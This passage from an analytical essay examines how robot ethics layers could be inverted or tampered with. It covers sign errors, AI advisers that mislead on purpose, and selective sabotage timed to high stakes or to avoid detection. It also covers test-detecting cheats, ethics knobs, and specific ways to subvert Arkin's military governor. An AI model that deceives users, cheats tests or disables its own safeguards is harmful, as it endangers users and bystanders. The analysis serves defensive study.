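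Two designs can also be similar without one being likely to turn into the other. A sign error would do the kind of damage he describes only if the system remained competent afterwards and nobody noticed in time to stop it.

Whether the altered robot is still competent depends on where the error is. In the shell game, the minus sign came after all the predictions, so it left them intact. Removing the minus sign in the exponent of the sigmoid would have the same effect, because it would turn every score $q$ into $1 - q$ and so reverse the ranking. But if the line that guesses where the proxy human is going picked the button with the larger angle instead of the smaller, the ethical robot would do nothing while its partner walked to the wrong button, and would point to the correct button when its partner was already on the way there. The robot would be useless but would never mislead anyone.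 Most single-character errors in a complex program probably make it useless like this or crash it, and only those in the evaluation produce a capable opponent.

A complete inversion should also be easy to notice. Vanderelst and Winfield describe the proxy human's choice as essentially random, so a player without a robot would win about half the time. She would always win with the ethical robot and always lose with the aggressive one. An unaided player has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing ten games in a row, so after ten straight losses she would have good reason to suspect her assistant. Any serious testing before release should catch an accidental inversion, though sign errors have slipped into real learned systems, as a later section describes.

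Testing helps less against a change someone makes after release, or against a system that could do irreversible damage before anyone counted ten losses. It can also miss an inversion that appears only under certain conditions. For example, the Asimov robot with a minus sign in the "otherwise" part of its rule could pass any number of tests in which nobody gave it an order.

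## Would real people follow a robot that misleads them?

The aggressive robot could do harm only by pointing, which worked because Vanderelst and Winfield had programmed the proxy human to believe the gesture. A real person can ignore a pointing robot, especially if it has been wrong before. Nobody seems to have repeated the shell game with people, so the evidence has to come from experiments on guide robots and AI advisers.

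### The staged fire

In the best-known experiment, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) let people watch a robot do an ordinary task and then put them in a mock emergency with it (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*). Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the procedure. The volunteers, mostly college students, did not know the purpose of the study. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and steered by a hidden researcher led them to a conference room to fill in a survey. For some of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

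Once the door was closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the robot, now lit up in red, pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway they had come in by. That doorway had exit signs.

Published counts differ. Ubergizmo (2016), a technology news site, reported that 26 of 30 participants followed the robot, two stayed in the room and the researchers excluded the other two. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left through the marked exit. The two counts would be consistent if the 42 were the 26 from the main experiment plus 16 from extra trials in which the robot failed more obviously. In that case, 11 of those 16 still followed it. In some of the extra trials, an experimenter told the volunteers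 that the robot had broken down. In others, the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture, and some people still obeyed.

The researchers suspect that the volunteers, under time pressure, saw the robot as an authority figure. But the volunteers also had better reasons to follow it than the headlines suggested. There was an exit at the back, and the way they had come in led through smoke. The robot's earlier mistakes were in finding a meeting room, which is only weak evidence about whether it could lead people to a fire exit. Each person also made only one decision, so the experiment cannot show what people would do after the robot had already sent them somewhere dangerous.

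### Attempts to repeat or qualify the result

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), a virtual-maze study by the same group, suggests instead that people are less willing to follow a robot that has guided them badly. Across two online experiments, 235 participants had to find the exit of a simulated office, either for a bonus or to "survive", and chose before each of two rounds whether to use a guide robot. Self-reported trust was 53% lower if the robot had taken a long detour or stopped in a corner with no exit. Trust also correlated strongly with the decision to use the robot (0.745, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

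Georgia Tech attributes the difference to the realism of the staged fire. That may be right, but people in the maze had also seen the robot fail at finding exits, the skill that mattered.

People must also notice that a robot has failed. In pilot trials for the maze study, one robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, then started again, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another kept driving into a wall near the exit, and participants did not understand that it had failed.

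Few studies have repeated these tests with physical robots. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) knew of only one by researchers outside his own group that tested a physical robot on evacuees, and that robot influenced about 12% of them. In a simulation described in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), a robot and a crowd went to different exits, and most participants followed the crowd. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found in a similar simulation that people were more likely to side with the robot if it explained itself, even if the explanation contained no information. An altered robot that can talk may therefore be more dangerous than one that can only point.

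*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) acknowledges that the group's overtrust experiments left many factors unexplored, including people's attitudes to automation and how human the robot looks. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) already cites overtrust as one reason to prefer robots that keep out of evacuees' way over robots that lead them.

### Advisers that are wrong on purpose

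The closest match to the aggressive robot is a set of experiments with AI advisers instructed to mislead. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 two-choice questions on topics such as physics and probability. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. Students could change their own answers afterwards. The model was right in all of the first four conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

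Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the final question was one the student had little confidence in answering, and the adviser was right about half the time. In the third, with 420 students, the final question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong. Some of these 420 students got a one-line hint naming an answer instead of a conversation.

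| Final question | Adviser | Feedback | Followed after four right answers | Followed after four wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low confidence | Conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Low confidence | Conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| High confidence | Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| High confidence | Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| High confidence | Hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| High confidence | Hint | No | 19% | 16% |

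Students complied less after errors only when they found out about them. Without feedback, compliance did not fall even when the adviser's advice was always bad, and the difference between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance.

A pointing robot is more like the hint than the conversation, which suggests that players would rarely follow it. But the students who got hints were about 95% confident in their own answers, whereas a shell-game player is guessing. Students often gave in on questions they were unsure about, though Jones and colleagues did not test hints on those questions. A player with no idea where the ball is would probably follow the robot's gesture most of the time, at least at first.

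A second project suggests that bad advice can also lead people to answer questions they would otherwise decline. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who were asked six questions about small visual details in films and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that their AI system nearly always got wrong. One experiment, with 812 people and no money at stake, also measured confidence. Participants with access to the AI asked for its advice on an average of 5.44 of the six questions. They declined to answer 1% of the time, compared with 17% for those without access. Their rate of correct answers was lower (10% versus 28%), but their confidence was higher (76 versus about 30 out of 100).

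Paying ten cents for a correct answer and deducting ten for a wrong one reduced requests for advice to 4.93 out of six and raised correct answers to 17%. People do become more careful when mistakes cost them money, but here they still did worse than people who had no adviser. These experiments varied access and payment, not feedback, so they don't show whether people would have learned from their errors. A shell-game player who doesn't know where the ball is should usually not bet, and an assistant that always has an answer makes the player less likely to decline.

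Advice can also harm third parties. In *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, a review of research on how AI affects people's ethics, Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) describe a large experiment in which advice to break ethical rules for profit was as effective from an AI as from a human. Because the people who took that advice stood to gain from it, the experiment is weaker evidence about a robot that works against its own user.

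### What this means for the two altered robots

The competitive robot doesn't need a person's trust, because it goes for the reward itself. But the robot is so small that a person could step around it. In the experimenters' layout, she could also use it as a guide to the correct button and get there first, because she walks much faster. A quicker or stronger robot would take the reward anyway.

The aggressive robot depends on trust only when the player has chosen the right cup, which happens in about half of her games. If she follows its gesture with probability $f$, she wins

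$$\frac{1-f}{2}$$

of her games, compared with half when she plays alone. If she complies as often as the unsure students did after four wrong answers (61%), she wins about 20% of the time. If she complies as rarely as the confident students who had seen four wrong hints (6%), she wins 47%, and the robot has almost no effect.

A robot that *always* misleads also gives the answer away. Once the player understands the pattern, she can win every game by keeping her cup whenever the robot points elsewhere and switching whenever it stands still. An attacker who wanted to do lasting damage would therefore have the robot help most of the time. This takes slightly more than changing a sign, because the program also needs a condition for when to mislead. The experiments suggest that this approach would work. After four correct answers, with feedback each time, two thirds of the students gave up a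 correct answer they had been almost certain of.

### A robot that misleads one time in twenty

How long would it take a careful user to become suspicious of such a robot? Assume that an unaltered robot gives wrong advice by honest mistake in 1% of encounters. The altered one misleads in 5% and makes the same mistakes in the rest, so its advice is wrong in

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.01 = 0.0595$$

of encounters, or about 6%. Assume also that the user always learns afterwards whether the advice was right, and that she starts out thinking there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone has tampered with her robot.

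The altered robot is 5.95 times as likely as the unaltered one to give wrong advice, so each piece of wrong advice multiplies the odds of tampering by 5.95. Each piece of correct advice multiplies them by 0.95. It takes about 35 correct pieces of advice to cancel out one wrong piece, but the altered robot gives wrong advice once every 17 encounters on average, so the evidence of tampering builds up.

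If suspicion is reasonable once tampering is more likely than not, the number of encounters she needs is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 999}{p\,\ln(p/e) + (1-p)\,\ln 0.95}$$

where $e$ is the honest error rate and $p = 0.05 + 0.95e$ is the altered robot's total rate of wrong advice. The denominator is the average evidence she gains per encounter.

| Honest error rate | Altered robot's rate of wrong advice | Encounters needed |
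| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | about 46 |
| 1% | 6.0% | about 120 |
| 5% | 9.8% | about 370 |
| 10% | 14.5% | about 690 |

These are averages, and luck could shorten or lengthen the wait considerably. If she started with a 1 in 100 suspicion and an unaltered robot made mistakes 1% of the time, she would need about 80 encounters. Two would be enough with a robot that misled her every time. Sabotage is easier to hide when unaltered robots make more mistakes.

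Real users will not behave like this ideal one. In the maze study, many people gave up on a robot after a single bad performance, which would protect them from the altered robot but also make them abandon many good ones. In the study by Jones and colleagues, most of the unsure students made the opposite mistake and followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times out of four. Users also often don't learn whether the advice was right. If a user finds out in only one encounter out of ten, she needs 1,200 encounters instead of 120 to detect the altered robot, and she can't detect it this way at all if it misleads her only when she will never find out.

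When every game has the same stakes, a player is still better off with the altered robot than without it. She wins about 94% of her games if she always follows it and half if she plays alone. Ignoring honest mistakes, and assuming each bet pays as much as it risks, following the robot leaves her worse off than playing alone only if the bet on the sabotaged game is more than 19 times the usual one. The robot can therefore do real damage only if it saves its bad advice for when the stakes are highest for her.

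Noting how much was at stake each time can also help the user tell sabotage from a fault, since a worn sensor should fail on small bets as often as on large ones. The error rate alone is not enough, because a worn sensor could also make a robot wrong 6% of the time. Students who had feedback from the consistently wrong adviser rated the idea that it was mistaken at 5.7 out of 7, and the idea that it had orders to mislead them almost the same, at 5.9.

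## Who could change a robot's ethical rules, and how hard would it be?

Altering a robot in any of these ways requires access to the code that ranks its outcomes. In the shell game this took no effort, because the experimenters had written the program. For robots in everyday use, Vanderelst and Winfield name three people who might do it: a dishonest manufacturer, an owner or technician with access to adjustable settings, and a malicious hacker. They consider the hacker the most serious risk. But the hacker has the hardest job, since the manufacturer already controls all the code and the owner controls whatever the manufacturer has left adjustable.

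### The manufacturer

Vanderelst and Winfield draw a comparison with Volkswagen. In 2015 the company admitted that it had sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and turned on full exhaust cleaning only during them. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Laboratory tests had failed to detect this for years, but it came out after researchers measured exhaust on ordinary roads.

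A robot maker would gain nothing from the aggressive shell-game robot. The competitive robot is closer to what a dishonest maker would want, except that it would pursue the maker's profit instead of its own reward. Vanderelst and Winfield expect such a maker to be much subtler than they were and to target naive or vulnerable users.

Suppose a household robot recommends products, and its maker adds profit to the desirability value with a small weight:

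$$q = q_h + 0.1\,q_m$$

Here $q_h$ is how good the product is for the user, and $q_m$ is 1 for the maker's own brand and 0 for any other. If a rival's product scores 0.80 for the user and the maker's scores 0.75, the totals are 0.80 and 0.85, and the robot recommends the maker's. If the rival's product scores more than 0.1 higher for the user, the robot recommends the rival's. An inspector who tests the robot with clearly good and clearly bad products will find nothing wrong. The bias appears only in close calls, where either recommendation could be reasonable, so the inspector would need statistics on many such calls to detect it.

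Occasional sabotage is easier to find, as long as the robot can't detect when it is being tested. A robot that misleads its user at random in 5% of encounters has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 59 tests. A robot that detects tests, as Volkswagen's software did, and behaves correctly during them will pass every test.

Vanderelst and Winfield think no technical measure would reduce this risk. To encourage companies to behave ethically, they rely on the damage to a maker's reputation if its misconduct is discovered, and on ethical standards such as BS 8611, a British guide to robot design. Volkswagen is a discouraging example because it had a lot of reputation to lose and cheated anyway. The case also suggests that Vanderelst and Winfield are too pessimistic about technical measures, since the cheating was exposed by one, measurements taken on the road.

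Public pressure works better on policies that a company announces. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, recounts how a Mercedes representative said in 2016 that the company's self-driving cars would always put their occupants first. He took the statement back after an outcry.

### A knob for the passenger

Some philosophers and lawyers want to give part of this choice to the machine's user. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose a control that lets the passenger of a self-driving car decide in advance whose life the car should favour if a fatal crash is unavoidable. In its simplest form, the knob has three settings: altruistic, which favours people outside the car; egoistic, which favours the passengers; and impartial, which gives every life equal importance, so the car normally takes the option with the fewest deaths.

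Their main reason for the knob is legal. A driver who stays on course and kills a pedestrian to save her own life can often plead necessity, a defence for people who cause harm to escape a serious danger they did not create. A programmer who made the same choice months earlier was never in danger, so many legal systems might not accept his plea. The knob returns the decision, and responsibility for the outcome, to someone whose own life is at stake.

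Contissa and colleagues also see problems with both alternatives. If the law made every car impartial, many people might refuse to ride in one, even if it were much safer than driving themselves. If manufacturers chose the rules, they would have a commercial reason to protect the passenger at everyone else's expense, because the passenger is the customer.

Because it is rarely certain who will die in a crash, the paper also describes a continuous version of the knob. Its position, $x$, is the weight on the passenger's life, and $1-x$ is the weight on the life of someone outside the car. For each option, the car multiplies the weight of the person at risk by that person's probability of death, then chooses the option with the lower result. Suppose the knob is at 0.6, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving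 scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying on course scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, staying on course would score 0.28 and the car would not swerve, though it would at the impartial setting of 0.5.

These are goal weights, like those in the Bristol robots, except that they always add up to one. As long as the knob stays between 0 and 1, neither weight can become negative, so no setting makes the car try to kill anybody, although the knob can still make the car extremely selfish.

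### How a permitted setting goes too far

In one example from Contissa and colleagues, the knob is at 0.95, and the car stays on course and kills a pedestrian rather than swerve and take a 10% chance of killing the passenger. In another, the passenger has valued her life at 99 times a stranger's, and the car kills the stranger to spare her a 2% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept the first choice and question whether the plea of necessity could still cover the second.

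The formula shows how quickly this happens near the end of the dial. If staying on course is certain to kill one pedestrian, the car does it whenever the passenger's risk from swerving is above $(1-x)/x$:

| Knob position | Passenger's life counts as | Car kills the pedestrian to avoid a risk above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 1 life | never |
| 0.60 | 1.5 lives | 67% |
| 0.80 | 4 lives | 25% |
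| 0.90 | 9 lives | 11% |
| 0.95 | 19 lives | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 99 lives | 1.0% |

Turning the knob from 0.50 to 0.60 raises the value of the passenger's life by half, while a slightly smaller turn, from 0.90 to 0.99, multiplies it by 11. A parent who turns the knob up "a bit more" because there is a child in the car could unknowingly go well past what a court would tolerate, since the car drives as usual until it has to choose between lives.

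A mistake in a settings file could do worse. Vanderelst and Winfield imagine ethical rules in a format that users can read and edit, and they worry that an owner or a support engineer will take a robot outside its "ethical envelope", the range of behaviour its designers consider acceptable. Suppose the knob's position were a number in such a file, and a technician authorised to edit it typed 6 instead of 0.6. If the program didn't check the range, the weight on other people's lives would be 1 − 6 = −5. This would completely invert the car's ethics. It would count a stranger's death as a benefit and, given several escape routes that were all safe for the passenger, would take the one most likely to kill somebody.

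A maker can prevent this mistake by having the program reject numbers outside the range. Deciding where the range should end is harder. Contissa and colleagues leave each legal system to set a limit on selfishness, and they suggest higher insurance premiums for passengers who favour themselves. They also cite the philosopher Patrick Lin's view that a manufacturer shares liability if its knob allows an illegal choice.

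Nyholm reports that Lin called adjustable ethics settings a "terrible idea" because some people might base theirs on racism or other unacceptable views. The knob that Contissa and colleagues propose can't express such a preference, because it distinguishes only between people inside and outside the car. However, they also consider extending its egoistic mode to the passenger's family, wherever those relatives are. A car that does this must recognise particular people and hold a list of those who count for more. Lin's objection applies directly to such a list if the owner can edit it.

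### The case for one compulsory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue from self-interest that the government should prescribe the same ethics setting for every car. They think individual choice creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated. As Bracanović summarises the process in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, even people who would willingly choose a self-sacrificing setting eventually notice that selfish drivers are taking advantage of them, and switch.

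In *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides, Pan (2022) gives a numerical example with three people in two cars. A compulsory harm-minimising setting leads to 1 expected death, compared with 1.5 under selfish settings.

These numbers follow if one car carries one person, the other carries two, and chance determines which car decides who dies. Harm-minimising cars always sacrifice the person who is alone, so one person dies. A selfish car saves its own occupants, which kills one person half the time and two people the other half, for an average of 1.5 deaths.

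The same assumptions show why choice unravels. Take one of the three, whom the example calls Johanna. She is equally likely to be any of the three people, and her own setting governs whichever car she is in. Her chance of dying in such a dilemma is:

| Johanna's setting | Everyone else minimises harm | Everyone else is selfish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimises harm | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Selfish | 1/6 | 1/2 |

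If everyone minimises harm, Johanna dies only when she is alone, so her risk is 1/3. If only she is selfish, she is safe whenever her car decides and dies only if she is alone when the other car decides, so her risk falls to 1/6. Being selfish lowers her risk by 1/6 in either column. But if everyone is selfish for this reason, they move from the top left cell to the bottom right, and each person's risk rises from 1/3 to 1/2. When only Johanna switches, the combined risk to the other two rises by twice as much as hers falls.

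The conclusion depends heavily on how many people ride in each car. If every car carried one person, one person would die under either system, so the compulsory setting would save nobody. Someone who always travels alone would be worse off under the compulsory setting even if the average person were safer, because he would die in every one of these dilemmas, compared with half of them if all cars were selfish. The argument for the compulsory setting is stronger for pedestrians, who have no setting of their own and gain nothing from anybody else's selfish one.

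It also assumes that people would ride in these cars. Surveys by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, which Nyholm describes, found that people want *other* people's cars to minimise harm but prefer their own to protect them. If a compulsory setting kept enough people in ordinary cars, the extra crashes could easily kill more people than the setting saved in rare dilemmas. Nyholm warns against relying too much on these surveys because few respondents had any experience of self-driving cars.

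A compulsory setting would stop owners from choosing a bad value by accident. But it would also give them a motive to tamper, since the selfish setting lowers its owner's risk whatever other owners do. Owners who could have legally turned a knob would now have to pay somebody to change the software, and some probably would. The state would then have to check the settings of cars on the road as well as new ones.

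Bracanović rejects both systems. In his view, a car with a selfish setting uses strangers merely as a means to its passenger's survival, and a compulsory setting does the same to whoever is in the minority. He adds that people might fear cars that could sacrifice them, much as they would fear a hospital that killed one patient to give organs to five. He thinks cars should have no rule for choosing between lives.

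As a compromise, Nyholm suggests general limits on how any car may crash, within which an owner could choose to be more altruistic than the law requires. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (Formosa, 2022) similarly argues for compulsory default settings with limited user control. Both proposals still need someone to set the limits and a program to enforce them.

### The case for a tunable care robot

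The argument for adjustment is stronger for robots that live with people and face small ethical choices every day. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, point out that care homes and cultures expect different things from a robot, and that building a separate set of rules for each place is expensive. They cite an estimate that adapting a self-driving car to one region would take nearly 200 ordered rules. They propose instead a robot with a "character" that its operators can tune.

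They tested it only in simulation, on a robot that reminds an elderly resident to take medicine. The resident postpones the reminder, then acknowledges it, but does not take the dose. The robot can alert a care worker, which protects the resident's health but reduces her independence. It can only record the missed dose, which protects her independence but puts her health at risk. It can also remind her again.

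A fixed rule requires the robot to report a dose that the resident has acknowledged but not taken. The robot may break this rule only if a store of past judgements by an experienced care practitioner supports doing so and the action fits the robot's character. That character consists of three numbers: the weight the robot gives to the resident's independence, the weight it gives to her wellbeing, and the level of risk it accepts.

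Ramanayake and Nallur tested four characters in six cases, which differed in how important the medicine was and how many doses the resident had already missed. In the three most dangerous cases, such as a missed dose of insulin, all four robots alerted the care worker because the practitioner's judgements did not support breaking the rule. The robots behaved differently from one another only when less was at stake. This is an advantage over the ethical knob, which has no such limit between its two ends.

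Two ethicists then rated the behaviour of each robot in each case from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5. Of the 48 ratings, 37 were 4 or 5. The only rating below 3 went to the robot with the most moderate character, in a case where the resident had already missed two doses of a painkiller. The robot put too much weight on her wellbeing to simply record the missed dose, and too much on her independence to call the care worker, so its only remaining option was to keep asking her to take it. An operator who wanted to be cautious might well have picked the same three moderate numbers.

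The scale for risk hides another trap. The robot accepts an action only if its risk is below

$$\frac{e^{C/4.17} - 1}{10}$$

where $C$ is the operator's setting. The formula gives a limit of about 0.23 at a setting of 5 and about 1.0 at a setting of 10. An operator who assumes that 10 means twice as much risk as 5 is wrong by a factor of more than two.

Operators can also tune the robot by editing the stored judgements. In each situation, the robot finds the three most similar cases and takes a vote weighted by similarity. A nearly identical case gets a weight of 10, enough to outvote the other two unless they are also very close. One wrong entry can therefore decide what the robot does in that situation, without any change to the three character numbers. Such errors are traceable because the system logs which cases influenced each decision and can explain in plain sentences why it broke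 a rule.

Vanderelst and Winfield recommend leaving out adjustable ethics settings, so that neither users nor engineers can access the rules. This seems right for cars, where a wrong setting can kill a stranger. But a care robot with no settings would impose one institution's idea of independence on everyone, so for reminders about painkillers, a limited range of adjustment probably does more good than harm.

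### Attackers

An attacker can turn a machine against people even if it has no ethical rules to change. In 2015, for example, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist was driving it, and showed that they could interfere with its brakes, transmission and steering. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles to update their software.

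An attacker who edits a robot's decision rule can then leave, because the robot will go on choosing harmful actions using its own predictions. An attacker who only controls the motors has to decide what the robot should do at each moment. Editing the rule also requires finding it, and it may not be stored on the robot. In the shell game, a desktop computer controlled the two Nao robots over a wireless link. An intruder in the Nao itself could probably have made it walk or point, but the line that Vanderelst and Winfield changed was presumably on the desktop.

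In *Hacking Robots Before Skynet* (2017), Cesar Cerrudo and Lucas Apa of the security company IOActive reported nearly 50 vulnerabilities in robots and robot software from six makers, including SoftBank Robotics, which makes the Nao and the larger Pepper. Some would have let an attacker take over a robot completely. In 2018 they demonstrated ransomware on a Nao, which changed the robot's behaviour programs so that it stopped its normal work and demanded payment in bitcoin. They expected the attack to work on Pepper too. They had warned SoftBank more than a year earlier and said they knew of no fix.

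That year Alberto Giaretta, Michele De Donno and Nicola Dragoni also published *Adding Salt to Pepper*, a security assessment of Pepper alone. They found flaws that could let an outsider take control of the robot, and they proposed fixes.

In March 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that the Go1, a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree, contained an undocumented remote-access service that let outsiders reach robots connected to the internet. Unitree shut the service down. In September 2025 the two researchers disclosed a flaw in Unitree's newer Go2 and B2 robot dogs and G1 and H1 humanoids that gave anyone within Bluetooth range full administrator rights. One compromised robot could also pass the attack on to others nearby. Unitree said later that month that it had fixed most of the problems and would send out updates.

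An intruder with administrator rights can replace any program on the robot, including any ethics layer. On such a robot, breaking in would be the difficult step. Changing the rules would be fairly easy for somebody who understood the program, and easier still if the rules were in a readable file.

There seems to be no published case of an attacker altering a robot's ethical rules. The closest is probably the ransomware on the Nao robot, which changed the robot's behavior, but that robot had no ethical rules to alter. The lack of cases is weak evidence that such rules are safe, because hardly any robots outside laboratories have an ethics layer to attack.

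Vanderelst and Winfield fear that somebody could change the ethics settings across a whole fleet of driverless cars and turn them into lethal weapons. They argue that explicit rules make this easier, which other researchers dispute. The effect of an attack would depend largely on what the settings control. Turning the ethical knob to full egoism in every car in a city would have no effect on most days, because the knob matters only when a fatal crash is already unavoidable. To make the cars attack people, the altered rule would have to rank ordinary driving manoeuvres and be able to make the car carry out the top-ranked one, as the layer on the Bristol robots could.

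## Can the restraints on a military robot be switched off or reversed?

The ethics layer on an armed robot already controls whether a weapon may fire, so an attacker would not have to give it more control over the robot. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed the best-known layer of this kind, the ethical governor, with a three-year, $300,000 grant from the US Army. His team also designed a way for the robot's operators to override it.

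### How the governor decides

The governor sits between the robot's controller and its weapons. When the controller proposes an attack, the governor checks it against two sets of stored constraints, prohibitions and obligations. Prohibitions come from the laws of war, which protect hospitals and cultural property, or from the limits of the mission, such as a ban on attacks outside a certain zone. Obligations, such as a requirement to engage enemy convoys, come from the rules of engagement, a military's instructions on when to use force.

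The governor permits an attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does:

$$G = \lnot(F_1 \lor \dots \lor F_m) \land (O_1 \lor \dots \lor O_n)$$

Here each $F$ is true when a prohibition applies, each $O$ is true when an obligation applies, and $G$ is the governor's permission. A robot with no obligations can never fire. Arkin told Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation, that he starts by assuming a robot may carry a weapon but never use it by itself, then adds narrow cases in which a person has obliged it to.

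If an attack passes this test, the governor searches for the weapon and release point with the least expected harm to civilians and buildings, and weighs that harm against the target's military importance. If the attack fails the test, the governor blocks it. The governor is therefore mostly a veto filter, though it can also adjust an attack. It never picks a target.

Arkin's team tested the governor in simulation, on an unmanned aircraft with hypothetical weapon statistics. In one test, the aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. The team based this scenario on a 2006 news report that the US military had declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. In another test, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor chose a weapon release point that spared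 both buildings but could have killed the people in the taxi. The team made the large assumption that robots would eventually be able to tell enemies from civilians accurately.

### Who writes the rules, and who can overrule them

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) splits the work of loading a robot's constraints between one person who writes the rules of engagement and another who translates them into a form the robot can use. Both are responsible for the result, as is any developer who adds a constraint. The prohibitions from the laws of war stay in a long-term store, which operators learn about in training, while mission-specific constraints go into a short-term one.

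Before each mission, a program called the responsibility advisor checks the operator's identity and date of training. It shows him every obligation to use force, and he must accept them one by one. Then it shows him any prohibitions that have changed since his training and asks him to type his name. In a trial where an experimenter played an inexperienced user, the program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The trial does not show whether reading them would change an operator's decision.

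The operator can also overrule the governor during a mission, either to stop the robot from firing or to let it fire when the governor would block it. Arkin described the control for stopping fire to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, as a big red button that says "don't shoot". It takes effect immediately and needs only one person.

Making the robot fire when the governor has blocked it is harder. The operator first reads an explanation of each constraint he would violate and ticks it off. Two authorised people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, must then send separate coded messages in the right order, and neither message may come from the robot. The system reports the override to military lawyers and, in the 2009 design, to international authorities.

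The argument for allowing overrides comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that a leader facing an imminent catastrophe may have to break the laws of war and accept the guilt. Arkin and colleagues would let only humans make that choice. But they generally advise against such overrides and say it may be wise to omit them, because then the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

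### Four changes to the governor

The controller in the simulated tests proposed an attack on every enemy group it identified. Arkin's team designed it this way to demonstrate the governor, and expected a real robot's controller to have its own ethical limits. The table shows what the simulated aircraft would probably do after each of four changes, based on how the governor works. The enemy convoy is on open ground inside the mission zone, with no civilians nearby.

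| Change | Enemy fighters in a cemetery | Enemy convoy | Civilian convoy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Holds fire | Fires | Holds fire |
| Governor removed, weapon enabled | Fires | Fires | Holds fire |
| Cemetery rule deleted | Fires if expected civilian harm is low | Fires | Holds fire |
| Civilians relabelled as enemies | Holds fire | Fires | Fires |
| Permission negated | Fires | Holds fire | Holds fire |

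The effect of removing the governor depends on what the weapon does when the governor sends no decision. If the weapon fires unless something stops it, the aircraft attacks every enemy it identifies, wherever they are, and no longer looks for a less harmful release point. If the weapon stays locked until it receives permission, an attacker must also forge that permission. Arkin and colleagues describe permission as a variable that enables the weapons when it is true, which suggests the second, safer design.

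Deleting a prohibition exposes whatever that prohibition alone protected, while deleting an obligation can only make the robot fire less. Without the cemetery rule, the aircraft would still avoid hospitals and stay inside its zone, so any number of test flights without a cemetery would look normal. An attacker could also disable the rule without deleting it, because each constraint in the prototype is marked active or inactive, and the governor ignores inactive ones. However, Arkin's design requires permission from two people for changes to the long-term store.

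**Relabelling a protected category** leaves every constraint intact, so an inspector who reads the constraints will find nothing wrong. If the robot's perception labels civilians as enemies, the controller proposes attacks on them and the governor treats them as legitimate targets. The estimate of civilian harm also fails, because it leaves them out. If the false label reaches only the governor, the controller still classifies them as civilians and proposes no attack on them, but the robot may kill more of them as bystanders.

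Lowering the certainty the robot needs before it treats someone as an enemy would have some of the same effect and be less obvious. If the robot's estimates are accurate, four in ten of the targets it identifies with 60% certainty are not enemies. In this design, the thresholds are set before each mission, so lowering one might look routine.

In the earlier comparison of designs, a delivery robot with a negated veto filter stopped moving because its controller proposed only harmless routes. This aircraft's controller routinely proposes lethal attacks. If the governor's permission is negated, it allows attacks that break a prohibition or that nobody has ordered, and blocks the rest. The aircraft would attack enemies beside hospitals, outside the mission zone or while surrendering, but would not carry out ordered attacks that broke no prohibition. It still wouldn't target civilians, because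 the controller never proposes that.

So a veto filter on an armed robot offers little protection once someone has altered it. If the military controller had its own ethical limits, as Arkin's team expected, those limits would help against three of the four changes, but not against false labels that the controller and the governor share.

The governor also has one component that someone could invert in the same way as the shell-game robot, the search for the least harmful release point. Putting a minus sign in front of the harm estimate would make the aircraft choose the most destructive option that no prohibition rules out. It would also defeat the limit on acceptable harm, since a negative number always falls below it. Changing the comparison between release points from "less than" to "greater than" would instead leave the aircraft with no release point, because the search starts from an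 infinite value and nothing is greater than infinity.

### An override that works by negation

The fourth change is closer to the original design than it looks. Arkin and colleagues call the override the functional equivalent of negating the permission variable, and they implement it with an exclusive "or", an operation that flips the governor's verdict whenever the override is on:

| Governor | Override | Weapon |
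| --- | --- | --- |
| Forbids | Off | Cannot fire |
| Forbids | On | Can fire |
| Permits | Off | Can fire |
| Permits | On | Cannot fire |

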